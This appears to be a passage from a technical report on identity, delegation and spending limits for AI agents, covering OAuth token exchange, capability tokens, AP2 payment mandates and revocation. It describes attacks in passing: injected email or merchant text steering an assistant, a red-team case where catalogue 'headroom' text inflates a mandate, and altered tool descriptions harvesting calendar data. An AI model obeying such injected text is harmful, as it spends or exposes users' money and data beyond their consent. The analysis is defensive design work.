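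If the "act" line were missing, the token would let the assistant impersonate Ana. According to Jones and colleagues, a request without an actor token can only lead to impersonation. Even when the assistant sends one, the authorization server can omit the actor from the token it issues, so a company can use token exchange and still have logs that show only Ana. The server should also require the assistant to authenticate before the exchange. Otherwise, a thief with one of Ana's tokens could exchange it for others.

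The exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one. If the company cancels Ana's original token, the expenses token will normally keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts one minute.

A tool server can use the same procedure. The airline's server is not allowed to forward the assistant's token to the reservation system, but it can exchange that token for one that the reservation system accepts and that still names Ana.

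### When the company's login system vouches for Ana

Token exchange is simplest when one authorization server covers every service. An outside company runs Ana's calendar, although her company's staff sign in to it with their work accounts. Under the usual OAuth procedure, the assistant would send her to the calendar's own approval page, and her company's login service would have no record that the assistant was now connected to the calendar.

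Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, route the connection through the login service instead:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant with her work account, and the login service gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant returns the statement to the login service and asks for access to the calendar.
3. The login service checks company policy and signs a short-lived grant. The grant names Ana, the assistant's client ID at the calendar company, and the calendar's authorization server as its only recipient. It can also list the access requested.
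4. The assistant presents the grant to that authorization server, which checks it and issues its own access token. The server can still narrow the access or refuse it.

Ana sees no approval page. The calendar company already trusts her employer's login service to identify her, and now also relies on it when deciding whether to connect the assistant. An administrator can approve the connection for all staff at once. This spares them dozens of prompts, but Ana may not realise that the assistant can read her calendar.

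Withdrawing the approval may not take effect immediately. In the draft's examples, a grant lasts about 17 minutes, but an access token obtained with one lasts a day. The method also isn't meant for programs that can't keep a secret, such as most desktop applications. Those should still send the user to an approval page. It also doesn't help with Ana's personal account at the airline, because the airline has no reason to accept her employer's login.

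The grant always identifies Ana and the client, but the "act" field, which identifies the agent, is optional. Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for filling it to later work. They warn that a careless rule could let a client combine Ana's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and so exaggerate what that agent may do. They also say that the client's identity can't substitute for the agent's. As with metadata documents, many agents may share one client ID.

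The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to fill the gap. In it, the client ID identifies the registered application, the subject is whoever authorizes the action, and the actor is whoever carries it out. Both texts were still drafts in spring 2026, although Parecki (2026) told an IETF mailing list in May that several implementers were building parts of the grant.

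### The overlap of two sets of permissions

A server that knows both the user and the agent can limit each call to what both of them may do. If U is the set of actions open to the user and A the set open to the agent, the agent's effective permission is the overlap, U ∩ A. In the expenses system it might work out as follows:

| Action | Ana | The assistant | The assistant acting for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
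| Submit Ana's claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submit her manager's claim | No | Yes | No |
| Approve her team's claims | Yes | No | No |
| Change the account that receives her repayments | Yes | No | No |

The assistant serves the whole company, so it must be able to submit anyone's claim. If it used only its own identity, Ana could ask it to file a claim as her manager and the server would accept it, which is the confused deputy problem again. If the assistant impersonated Ana, the server would apply only her column, and a stranger's text in an email could lead the assistant to approve her team's claims or redirect her repayments.

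When a token names both Ana and the agent, a server still has to work out which permissions they share. The authorization server can do this and write the result into the token's scope, or the expenses server can look up both sets of permissions when the call arrives. The second method is slower but accounts for recent changes, such as Ana having changed jobs ten minutes ago.

The rule becomes awkward when an agent works for a group. South points out that OAuth was designed around individual users and that no widely used protocol supports shared agents. The white paper recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of everyone who will read its output. In a chat channel, that would limit the agent to the permissions that every member has. The finance director could then lose access to salary figures through the agent as soon as an intern joined the channel. The agent could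 instead send the answer privately to the director, but that defeats some of the purpose of a shared agent.

### How the hotel loses track of Ana

The hotel search adds a second agent, run by another company. Ana's assistant can't hand over one of its tokens, because each token names a single audience. It also can't reuse an identity assertion grant for another service. If it obtains a new token for the hotel agent, with Ana as the subject and itself as the actor, both are still identified after one hop.

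The hotel agent then calls a hotel's tool server. If it uses its own credential, which is the easiest way, the hotel's log will show that the hotel agent booked a room but won't mention Ana or her assistant. The hotel agent could instead obtain a token that names Ana and no actor, but then the hotel would believe that she had booked the room herself.

If the room was booked for the wrong week, the hotel has to ask the hotel agent's operator to find the matching request from Ana's company. Ana's company then has to match that request to her session. If any of these companies kept poor records, the booking can't be traced back to Ana.

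Token exchange can preserve the trail by putting one actor field inside another:

```
"sub": "ana@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "hotel-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the call, and the inner one came before it. The standard provides this field to record the chain of actors, but authorization servers don't have to fill it in. Prakash therefore goes too far in writing that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain. The hotel also has to trust that the server that issued the final token copied the earlier names correctly, since only that server's signature covers them.

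When deciding access, the standard allows the hotel to consider only Ana and the current actor, not earlier actors, which leaves a gap in the overlap rule. For example, Ana's company might not allow the assistant to see her passport number, while the hotel agent may read it for check-in. Ana's and the hotel agent's permissions both cover the passport number, so the assistant could obtain it by asking the hotel agent. The authorization server can prevent this by never issuing a token with broader access than the one it received. Jones and colleagues mention narrower tokens as one use of the exchange but leave the policy to each deployment.

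Transaction Tokens are a related proposal at the IETF for requests that pass through many services inside one organisation. When a call enters the airline's systems, a token records that Ana started it, and the booking, payment and loyalty services can all read that record. A version for agents adds fields for the agent and for the person or organisation behind it. Accounts differ on whether authority narrows along the way. NIST says the specification is meant to help ensure that it does, while Prakash finds no rules for narrowing in the agent version, so each service receives the same authority as the one before. Transaction Tokens stop at the organisation's boundary, so they don't cover the airline's calls to the hotel.

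### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, somebody has to contact an authorization server at every hop. Capability tokens avoid this by letting whoever holds a token add restrictions to it directly. Macaroons, a format from 2014, do it with a chain of message authentication codes (MACs):

1. The issuer takes a secret key K and the token's identifier, and computes a code, s₀ = MAC(K, identifier).
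2. Ana's assistant receives the token and adds a condition, such as "search only". It uses the old code as the key for a new one, s₁ = MAC(s₀, "search only").
3. The assistant passes on the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀.
4. The service that checks the token starts from K, repeats the calculation, and compares the result with s₁.

The hotel agent can add another condition in the same way. It can't remove "search only", because it would need s₀, which nobody can work out from s₁. However, every service that checks a macaroon needs K, and could therefore forge one. This may be acceptable inside one company, but the airline is unlikely to want to share K with every hotel. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids sharing a secret key by using public-key signatures.

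Adding restrictions without contacting the issuer makes permission harder to withdraw. If Ana disconnects her assistant, the issuer may not know that the hotel agent has a narrowed copy of the token or has passed another copy on. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify each other of security events almost immediately, but each service must have joined it and must act on the notice.

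Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. Its Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens come in a compact form for a single hop and a chained form for several. In the chained form, each party adds a signed block and can't alter the earlier ones. For the hotel search, a token might grow like this:

| Block | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ana's company | May search for hotels, book them and send email; at most three delegations; expires in 30 minutes |
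| Delegation | The assistant | Hotel agent may search and book; reason: "one extra night" |
| Delegation | The hotel agent | Temporary sub-agent may only search; reason: "compare prices" |
| Completion | The sub-agent | Hash of the result and what the work cost |

A tool server checks every signature and applies the restrictions in every block, so the sub-agent can't restore its permission to book. A temporary sub-agent uses its public key as its identifier and needs no registration, which would suit agents that exist for twenty seconds. The optional completion block contains by default only the agent's own account of its work, so a dishonest agent can sign a false account.

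The chain shows who signed the first block, which may not be the user. In Prakash's walkthrough, a system belonging to the user's organisation signs that block. A hotel could therefore trace a booking to Ana's company, but would learn that Ana was behind it only if the company had given her her own identity in the scheme.

### What the AIP tests measured

AIP adds very little delay. Prakash found that checking a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. A tool call without authentication took 0.30 milliseconds on average, and a compact token added 0.22. In ten runs where one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent delegated to another, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations stayed under 2.5 kilobytes. All the tests ran on one computer, so the times don't include fetching another company's public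 keys over the internet.

The security results are weaker than they first appear. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. But the 600 were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and a check that rejects an expired token once will reject it every time. The ordinary tokens failed to stop two of the six attacks, which were exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. AIP introduced both rules, and the ordinary tokens had no fields for them, though an OAuth system could add them. The tests didn't include a working OAuth deployment, which Prakash lists as a next step.

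They also did not include a manipulated agent that stays within its permissions, which Prakash says a token cannot prevent. Someone who captures an AIP token can replay it until it expires, unless another layer such as TLS stops them. The first version has no working revocation system and relies on token lifetimes of under an hour.

Prakash also scored AIP and ten other approaches on seven properties. Five of the properties, for seven of the approaches, are below:

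| Approach | Checked with a public key | Holder can narrow it | Detailed policies | Works across MCP, A2A and HTTP | Links result to authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Decentralised identifiers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SPIFFE | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Transaction Tokens | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Macaroons | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
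| AIP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other two properties are avoiding blockchains or heavy infrastructure, and suiting short-lived agents. AIP has all seven, and no other approach has more than four. Prakash chose the properties and awarded the scores, so AIP's top score is unsurprising. The table is more useful for showing what each approach lacks. SPIFFE, for instance, only aims to identify programs, and a company could use it alongside a delegation scheme. Prakash likewise sees AIP as complementing MCP's OAuth login, since OAuth authenticates the connection and AIP authenticates the chain of delegation.

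For now, nested actor fields look more practical for companies that already share an authorization server, because they extend software those companies run. Capability tokens have a clearer advantage when agents from many organisations delegate to one another quickly, but the hotel then has to support the format, and Prakash reports no production use of AIP.

### Consumers and their agents

NIST warns that companies may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from a human, especially if the consumer has shared a password with it.

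If the airline offers an OAuth login, Ana can approve her personal assistant on the airline's page, and the airline can record Ana and the assistant separately. But many agents use websites by reading the screen and clicking, as a person would. South notes that these agents bypass the controls on tool servers and effectively impersonate the user. If Ana's agent logs in to the airline's website with her password, a Web Bot Auth signature could still show the airline that the visitor is an agent.

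A first visit is even harder, because Ana may not have an account with a small hotel. South describes one proposal, KYAPay, which combines verified identity details and payment information in a single signed token. The agent could present the token to open an account and pay in one step. The hotel would have to trust whoever verified the details.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is considering agent authenticators that would be bound to a user's identity. NIST says this work is still at an early stage and expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

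### Binding a permission to a face

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes using the user's face to create the permission itself. The proposed system, BIND, relies on an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can correct some errors.

Before Ana's agent books a hotel, her device combines the agent's identifier with a description of what it may do, encrypts them, and applies the error-correcting code to produce a string of bits, c. A camera scans her face, and software converts the scan into a string of the same length, b. The device combines the two strings with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result, b ⊕ c, is the main part of the agent's delegation token.

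When the agent needs access, it presents the token to an identity service that has an earlier scan of Ana's face, b′. The service combines that scan with the token:

b′ ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = c ⊕ (b ⊕ b′)

The result is c with errors wherever the two scans differ. If both scans are of Ana, the code should be able to repair the errors, and the service recovers the encrypted identifier and permissions. A different face produces too many errors to repair, and the service recovers nothing useful. The best-performing version could correct errors in about 14% of the bits, or roughly 430 of the 3,072 bits that a 1,024-bit message requires.

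The team tested this on three collections of face photographs. The best result was on a set of frontal portraits, where one version succeeded for 96% of genuine pairs with no false matches. Longer messages were less reliable, and with 4,096 bits the same version succeeded 84.8% of the time. With 1,024 bits, it succeeded 93.3% of the time on one of the other collections, with 0.12% false matches, and 89.2% of the time on the other, with no false matches.

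The true rate of false matches could be as high as about 0.6%, even though the test found none. The percentages for the portraits move in steps of 0.2, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind, too few to rule out a rate that low. Genuine users would also be rejected at times. At a 96% success rate, one genuine token in 25 would fail, and the agent would have to ask Ana for a new scan. She may have left hours earlier, because the identity service compares the scans only when the agent presents its token.

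Benjamin and colleagues say BIND gives proof of delegation that the user can't later deny. But the identity service stores the earlier scan unencrypted unless it adds further protection. Anyone with a copy could combine it with an agent and permissions they chose, and the service would accept the result as Ana's. The proof therefore depends on the security of the service's database. The tests used photographs, without working agents or attackers, and the team left a rigorous security analysis for later.

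BIND also works poorly for agents that delegate during a task. If the hotel agent creates a sub-agent partway through, the sub-agent needs a new scan from Ana. The team suggests asking for a scan only when a task is critical.

### Agents that act for no user

Some agents don't act for a particular user. Ana's company, for example, might run one every night to check all its bookings for fare drops. Jones and colleagues note that a party acting on its own behalf is neither delegating nor impersonating, so the agent can be the subject of its own token, with no actor field.

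An agent that acts without a user can do everything its own permissions allow, because no user's rights limit it further. The company therefore has to keep those permissions much narrower than it would for an assistant acting for a user. For example, the company could let the fare agent read flight numbers and prices but not passenger names, and report savings but not rebook anyone.

If such an agent runs under the account of the employee who built it, it inherits that person's access. When the person leaves, the agent may stop working, or the former employee's account may stay active. If the agent has its own identity, the registry can list an employee as responsible for it, and the company can change that name without changing the agent's permissions.

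Some agents switch between the two roles, as South points out. The fare agent may work alone at night and answer Ana's questions during the day. If it uses its night-time credential to answer her, she can learn about bookings she has no right to see. A separate credential for each role would prevent this and make the agent's role visible in the log, provided the agent's software, not the model, chooses the credential.

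### Keeping the user's name from the tool

Putting Ana's name in every call makes her agents accountable, but it also creates a detailed record of what she does. A hotel, an airline and a pharmacy that all receive "ana@company.example" can combine what they know about her. If a call also lists the chain of actors, the hotel learns which assistant her company uses and which outside agents it hires.

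The simplest protection, which Jones and colleagues recommend, is to include only the data the tool needs. This may mean representing the user by a pseudonym. The company's login service could call Ana "7f3k" at the hotel and "q92d" at the airline. Each business could still recognise her on a return visit or block her agent, but they couldn't match the two identifiers. If something went wrong, the company could look up who "7f3k" was.

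Parecki and colleagues recommend that the identity assertion grant contain the user's email address, the receiving service's own identifier for her, or both, so that the service can find or create her account. Including the email address is convenient, but it would let services match their records about her, which an identifier used by only one of them would not.

Verifiable credentials can be more selective because, as South and colleagues explain, they let a user or agent disclose only the claims that an interaction requires. The assistant could prove that its user works for Ana's company and qualifies for the corporate rate without identifying her. It could also hold separate credentials for her work and her private life. South adds that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could let an agent prove that it may read certain medical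 data while concealing its identity. Fitting such proofs into existing identity standards remains difficult.

None of these methods hides what the call contains. A hotel needs a guest's name at check-in, and an airline must know who is flying. Even without a name, the two companies could often match a late change to a Friday flight with a request for an extra night in the same city. Pseudonyms also leave a central record with the login service that issues them, which can see every service Ana's agents contact on her behalf. Verifiable credentials can avoid that record, since the assistant can present one without going back to the issuer each time.

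## How can an agent's authority be limited to one task?

A token that names both Ana and her assistant still permits everything that both are allowed to do at a service. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to buy one flight to Lisbon for at most 600 dollars. Her company doesn't limit her spending, so the airline would also sell her a 4,000-dollar business-class ticket. The assistant serves the whole company and has the same permissions. With this token, it could buy the expensive ticket or cancel every other trip Ana has booked.

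Scopes narrow this only a little. The airline might offer "bookings:read" and "bookings:write", and buying a ticket requires the second. A scope is a fixed label the airline's developers chose in advance, so it can't specify Ana's price limit or destination.

### From a scope to a detailed request

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a parameter to OAuth in which a client can describe exactly what it wants to do. They contrast reading someone's profile, which a scope can express, with transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant, which it can't. For Ana's flight, the assistant could replace "bookings:write" with this:

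```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "locations": ["https://tools.airline.example"],
    "actions": ["buy"],
    "destination": "LIS",
    "payee": "Example Airline",
    "maxTotal": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "600.00" },
    "maxTickets": 1,
    "validUntil": "2026-12-02T18:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

The "type" field is required and determines which other fields may appear. "locations" and "actions" come from a small set of reusable fields in the standard. That set has no field for a spending limit, a payee or an expiry time, so the airline would have to define the other five fields itself.

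The airline's authorization server shows Ana these details and, if she agrees, issues a token with the same limits. The server must refuse any request that contains an unknown field, so if the assistant's developer misspells "maxTotal", it returns an error instead of a token without that limit.

The airline's tool server then has to compare each call with the details, which takes more work than looking for a label. It also has to keep a record of past purchases. If the assistant buys a 250-dollar ticket and then another, each purchase looks acceptable on its own, but the second breaks the limit.

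Developers can also grant too much by accident, because a single object grants every combination of the values it lists. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" receives all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos must send two separate objects.

Servers also lack a general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another. A server built to handle flight purchases can determine that a 400-dollar limit fits within a 600-dollar one, but it can't make that comparison for an unfamiliar type of request. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let authorization servers publish a machine-readable description of each type, which an assistant could at least use to write a valid request for an unfamiliar airline.

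### What the user signs in a payment mandate

The most developed scheme for limiting an agent to one task is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance will continue standardising it.

AP2 puts the user's permission into signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. If Ana is present and the assistant has found a 540-dollar flight, the purchase works like this:

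1. The airline signs a checkout, a document containing the flight and its price, and sends it to the assistant.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates and puts the same hash of the signed checkout in each.
3. A "trusted surface" shows Ana the purchase. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, without a language model.
4. Ana approves, and the trusted surface has the mandates signed.
5. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, for example the company behind Ana's digital wallet. The provider checks it and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
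6. The assistant gives the airline the checkout mandate and the payment credential. The airline verifies the signature and confirms that the hash matches the checkout it sent.
7. The airline's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout, and the parties receive signed receipts.

If a manipulated assistant swapped in a 900-dollar flight after step 4, the hash would no longer match and the airline would have to refuse. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion protocol for online shopping, requires the checkout mandate to contain the whole checkout, including the merchant's signature. The airline would then find it hard to deny its offered price in a dispute.

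AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two ways to sign the mandate. Ana can sign it with a digital credential she holds after she approves, or the company that provides the assistant can sign it with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but it proves only that the company vouches for her approval, so the airline has to trust that the company asked her.

### Buying while the user is away

Ana may prefer to leave the assistant to watch for a fare below 600 dollars. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives similar examples, such as buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The agent must first repeat the task to the user, who confirms it with a fingerprint or a similar check.

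Ana then approves "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible payment conditions, including a price range, permitted payees, a date range and a total budget for repeated purchases. In its worked example, the mandate lasts an hour and allows up to 200 dollars at one named merchant. The agent uses it to pay 199 dollars.

An open mandate also names the assistant's public key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. When the fare drops, the assistant signs "closed" mandates for the actual flight and presents them with the open ones. The airline checks the flight against Ana's conditions, and the credential provider checks the price and the payee. Each must refuse if it finds a condition it doesn't understand. Splitting the checks also hides Ana's maximum from the airline, which might otherwise raise the fare to 599 dollars.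 If the airline isn't sure what Ana wants, it can require her to come back and confirm.

Small errors in writing the conditions could be expensive. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who followed that example and entered 600 to mean 600 dollars would limit Ana to six dollars. If the assistant correctly wrote 60000 but the credential provider's software treated the number as dollars, the limit would be 60,000 dollars.

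AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Injected text might still make the assistant choose a bad flight, but if the limits work, Ana loses at most 600 dollars.

The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorized, information they don't routinely exchange today.

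### The same mandate, used twice

Agents often repeat requests, for example when a reply is slow, and several sub-agents may work on one purchase at the same time. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined how this affects mandates in the first version of AP2. They found that the protocol did not require merchants to reject a mandate that had already been used, so a retry could buy a second ticket. It also did not strictly tie a mandate to its intended merchant at the moment of use, so an attacker who found a valid mandate in a log might use it somewhere else.

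The team proposed a verifier that sits between agents and merchants and makes two extra checks. First, it computes a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the action from the actual request, and refuses the request if the result differs from the hash of the permitted values in the mandate. Second, it accepts the random number in each mandate only once. It looks up and records the number in a single indivisible step, so if two copies of a mandate arrive together, only one can succeed.

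In simulations, neither check was enough alone:

| Checks made | Same mandate sent twice | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Accepted | Accepted |
| These plus context | Accepted | Refused |
| These plus single use | Refused | Accepted |
| All of them | Refused | Refused |

The pattern follows directly from how the checks work, so the perfect scores are not surprising. The time and memory measurements are more informative. At 10,000 requests per second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 for checking the signature, and the list of used numbers needed about 12 megabytes at its peak. The merchant was simulated too. Lan and colleagues point out that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining and using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

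Version 0.2 of AP2 added single-use numbers to stop someone from replaying a closed mandate, but an assistant with an open mandate can still sign a second closed mandate with a new number. Suppose a manipulated assistant uses Ana's open mandate to sign for two 550-dollar flights at once. Each is below her 600-dollar limit, but together they cost 1,100 dollars. AP2 forbids this unless the assistant has a receipt rejecting the first purchase. The credential provider and payment processor may refuse overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The protection therefore depends mainly on the assistant, which AP2 itself treats as a potential attacker.

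The credential provider is better placed to track the total spent if both payments pass through it. Even then, two requests arriving together might both read the full 600-dollar budget and succeed. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, proposes reserving the money before issuing permission to pay. The first request would reserve 550 dollars in one indivisible step, and the second would fail because only 50 remained. The approved request would then receive a single-use credential for that exact transaction.

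### Turning a sentence into limits

All these schemes need someone to write down the limits, but people seldom state them precisely. Ana is more likely to type "get me to Lisbon for the conference, around 600 dollars". She hasn't said whether the 600 dollars includes a suitcase, or whether 630 dollars would be acceptable for a direct flight.

An agent learns more about what a task requires as it works. The assistant may discover that the airline needs Ana's passport number, or that the only affordable flight lands in Porto and she will need a train. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from East China Normal University, identify this as a basic difficulty of authorizing agents. The user grants permission before the plan is complete, so the first grant has to allow for needs discovered later while still restricting what the agent can do. A grant that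 covers only one airline's flights would prevent the assistant from booking Ana's train, while one that covers "travel" would let it book almost anything.

The survey describes several ways to derive permissions from the task. El Helou and colleagues compare the meaning of the task with the available scopes and issue a token containing those that match. CAPMAS combines similar matching with macaroons, which are tokens whose permissions later holders can only narrow. But the cryptography preserves any mistakes made in the matching. For example, "Sort out my Lisbon trip" could easily match "bookings:write", which would also let the assistant cancel the return flight.

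MiniScope instead chooses permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, which should give a closer fit if the plan is sound. But if the assistant has already added an unnecessary step because of a stranger's text, the permissions may cover that step too. Conseca reduces this risk by deriving its rules only from sources that someone has designated as trusted. Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task, but as Zhou and Zhang note, a relevant action isn't necessarily authorized. For example, buying airport lounge access might make Ana's journey easier, but she hasn't agreed to pay for it.

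In another system, SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, compares the request with the approved description and carries out the operation itself. If Ana approved a particular flight at 540 dollars, the custodian would reject the same flight at 640. This is much more exact than matching scopes to a sentence, but it works only once a specific flight has been chosen, and each new operation needs another approval.

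In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) showed how translating a task into limits can fail. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they built a test version and attacked it. In one scenario, a user wants a camera for no more than 50 dollars. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of "headroom" and that the payee will be determined at checkout. The merchant's quote tool returns a price range of 50 to 80 dollars and no payee. The shopping agent's software converts this into a mandate with an 80-dollar maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.

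A sub-agent should have detected that the mandate exceeded the user's request, but a recent change to its prompt let it accept differences that the context seemed to justify. The trusted surface presented the 80-dollar ceiling and the missing payee restriction as normal leeway, and the user approved. The merchant then charged 80 dollars for the same camera. Every signature was valid, and the purchase complied with the mandate.

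The team recommends never raising a limit because of text from a merchant. Ordinary code should compare the proposed maximum with the user's own figure, and the approval screen should show the exact maximum and make it clear when the agent could pay anyone. That would have stopped this attack, because the user had given a number. It is less clear what figure the code should use when Ana has typed "around 600 dollars".

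### Asking for more, and approving without reading

Step-up authorization can handle an incomplete plan by letting an agent start with little access and request more when needed. Suppose the Lisbon fare excludes luggage, and adding a suitcase brings the total to 640 dollars. The airline's tool server rejects the purchase, the assistant asks the authorization server for a higher limit, and Ana decides whether to approve it.

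When a server refuses a request because a scope is missing, it can name that scope. The IETF draft adds an equivalent for detailed requests, in which the tool server may return a complete description of the permission it needs and the assistant can use that description directly in its next request. But this lets the tool server write the request that Ana sees. A dishonest server could request a limit of 2,000 dollars when 640 would be enough, so the approval page should show both the old limit and the new one.

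According to Tabata, the July 2026 version of MCP also clarifies that a client should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for more. Otherwise the new token might allow the assistant to add a suitcase but no longer to buy the flight. But an agent's access then tends to grow during a long task, because it keeps earlier permissions even after finishing the steps that needed them.

NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password triggers repeated login prompts on their phone until they press "allow" to make the prompts stop. An agent can have the same effect without an attacker, because its ordinary work generates the prompts and the user wants that work to continue. NIST gives no figures for how often people approve these requests or how carefully they read them. If Ana approves a request without reading it, the log still records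 her consent, so the approval is both a weak control and misleading evidence.

Prompts can also be used to deceive users. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to request a password. Aviv and colleagues add that such a question can imitate an AP2 approval without leaving the record that a trusted surface would.

A company can reduce prompts by settling routine cases in advance. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions together. Janus, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the calls those rules don't settle to an assistant that can ask the user. Blackburn and colleagues would let an agent act alone within its limits but require a person to approve the exact transaction if the payee is new or the amount is too high. For Ana,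 the assistant might choose a free seat without asking but stop if the ticket were in someone else's name.

### When a permission ends

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire. AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. That works well for a flight Ana wants this afternoon. But if she is waiting for a lower fare, the mandate may have to last for weeks, and she may change her mind before it expires.

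To withdraw an agent's authority, the user needs to revoke its token. The authorization server can publish a list of revoked tokens, which tool servers download at intervals, or a tool server can check the token with the authorization server on each call. Revocation takes effect sooner with live checks, but they delay every call, and the tool server needs a rule for handling calls when the authorization server is unavailable.

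The sample token in Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard lasts 3,600 seconds. Suppose Ana's assistant receives such a token at 14:00 and she disconnects the assistant at 14:12. How long the airline continues to accept the token depends on how its tool server checks:

| Tool server's check | Token accepted until | Gap after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | 15:00 | 48 minutes |
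| Revocation list, downloaded every five minutes on the hour | 14:15 | 3 minutes |
| Live check, with answers reused for 60 seconds and the last one obtained at 14:11:40 | 14:12:40 | 40 seconds |
| Live check on every call | 14:12 | None, except for calls that have already passed the check |

At one request per second, the first server would accept 2,880 more requests after Ana thought she had disconnected the assistant. A server that uses a list or reuses answers would accept requests only until its next check or until the token expires, whichever comes first. This limit assumes that the authorization server publishes the cancellation immediately and also cancels the refresh token.

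Blackburn and colleagues would let a server accept a recent stored answer for low-risk transactions but require a live check for high-risk ones. The airline could therefore reuse a stored answer when the assistant reads a timetable but ask again before charging Ana's card.

Cancelling the token may not stop work that has already begun. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes the plan, and that a queued action can outlast its approval. If the hotel agent has scheduled a booking for midnight, it needs to check Ana's permission again then, because its 14:00 check is no longer reliable.

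Delegation makes it harder to decide what else should stop when a grant of authority is revoked. The company can record its grants as a graph, with a link from each person or agent to every agent that received authority from them. Suppose Ana's assistant and her colleague Ben's assistant both use the same hotel agent. If Ana cancels her trip, shutting down the hotel agent would also interrupt Ben's booking. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes individual links instead. The hotel agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authority remains, in this case the one from Ben. A sub-agent that it created only for Ana would lose access because no other path leads to it.

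The remaining path should cover only Ben's work. If the hotel's tool server checks only that the hotel agent still has some valid authority, the agent could use permission from Ben to complete Ana's cancelled booking. The server has to check the path behind each call, and it can do this only if the call's token identifies the person and task the call serves.

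## What if an authenticated tool later changes its behaviour?

Even when the airline can verify Ana, her assistant and the exact task, the assistant still relies on the tools it calls. Suppose an administrator at Ana's company approves a remote hotel-search tool server in March, after reading its tool definitions and trying it out. In June the assistant connects to the same address, and the server authenticates with a valid certificate. Successful authentication proves that the server controls the private key for that address at that moment, but not that it is running the code the administrator tried in March or that it will run the same code tomorrow.

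Local tool servers usually come as packages from a public registry such as npm, a registry of JavaScript code. To publish a release, a developer logs in to an account that is allowed to publish under the package's name. A stronger login makes it harder for a thief to use the account, but the account's owner can still publish anything.

An ordinary MCP call also doesn't identify the tool definition the model read or the code that will carry out the call, as Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. The version number in the message refers to the protocol rather than the tool.

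### What can change under the same name

The hotel-search tool could change in any of these ways while keeping its name and passing every identity check:

| What changes | Example | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The description now tells the model to include the user's calendar | The assistant's software; Ana only if the software shows her |
| Code in a published package | A new release copies each booking to another address | Anyone who compares the two releases |
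| A package that the tool depends on | A date-handling library starts stealing keys | Anyone who inspects everything the tool installs |
| Code on a remote server | The operator starts keeping guests' passport numbers | The operator |
| Data or AI model behind the tool | A new ranking model favours one hotel chain | The operator, or only its supplier |
| Owner of the name or key | The operator sells its web address | Buyer and seller; sometimes others, through public records |

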